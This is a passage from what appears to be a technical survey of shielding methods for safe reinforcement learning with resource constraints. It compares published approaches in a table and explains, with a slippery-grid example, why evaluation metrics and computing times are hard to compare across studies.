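| Case | Guarantee | Treatment of the resource | Largest model reported | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | no violation | water level in the state | 602 game states for the tank; 15 × 9 cells for the grids | reward, violations, computing time |
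| Jansen and colleagues | limit on each action's risk over ten steps, none on total risk | no resource | about 10¹² states, analysed in parts | score, games won, computing time |
| Blahoudek and colleagues | battery never runs out, targets reached with probability 1 | level outside the state | 160,000 states | computing time, steps to the target |
| Ajdarów and colleagues | battery never runs out, goal stays reachable | level outside the state, exact meter | 22,434 states | survival, goals reached, computing time |
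| Junges, Carr and colleagues | no bad state, goal reached with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every allowed action | level in the state, noisy meter | 13,021 states | winning supports, reward, violations, computing time |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | total risk at most ν in each episode | data buffer in the state | over 100,000 states | reward, probability of failure |
| Heck and colleagues | total risk at most ν for four of their five new shields | battery in the state | about 87,000 states | probability of failure, choices allowed, speed, memory |
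| Online shielding | limit on each action's risk over h steps | no resource | full model never built | reward, games won, collisions, computing time |
| Nekoei and colleagues | no violation if the simulation and the historical limits hold | charge in a simulation | four devices, states not counted | fuel, battery wear, shortages |

The size of the largest models is little help in judging which method scales best. Jansen and colleagues use the models with the most states, but they split up the calculation and look only ten steps ahead. Junges and colleagues use models with far fewer states but up to 7.7 × 10²⁵ belief supports.

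### Why a higher number may not be better

The measures in the last column can rank the same two behaviours in opposite orders. On the slippery grid from the first section, an agent can walk straight across the ice in three moves or take the safe detour in five. Suppose it earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per move.

| Measure | Straight across | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| survival | 81% | 100% |
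| goal reached within 4 moves | 81% | 0% |
| goal reached within 5 moves | 81% | 100% |
| average return if a fall costs nothing extra | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| average return if a fall costs 10 points | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Adding one move to the time limit reverses the ranking by goals reached, and changing the penalty reverses the ranking by return. The experiments use different time limits and different penalties. In Refuel, whether the shielded rover did well or badly depended only on the time limit. Survival rates also depend on the length of the run.

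The comparison of the eight shields showed that the share of choices a shield allows also depends on the agent, so a single figure does not describe a shield.

Computing times can refer to different tasks. The times for Ajdarów and colleagues' shields are for computing an exact solution for every belief support that may occur. Junges and colleagues' search may stop with an incomplete region, and an online shield has to repeat its calculation at every decision. The programs are also written in different languages and ran on different computers.

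Results are easier to compare when two methods enforce the same no-risk specification on the same model. If both methods are exact, they must allow the same actions, so they can differ only in computing time and memory use. With a threshold between 0 and 1, even safe shields may allow different actions, so a fair comparison also needs the same agents, rewards and time limit.
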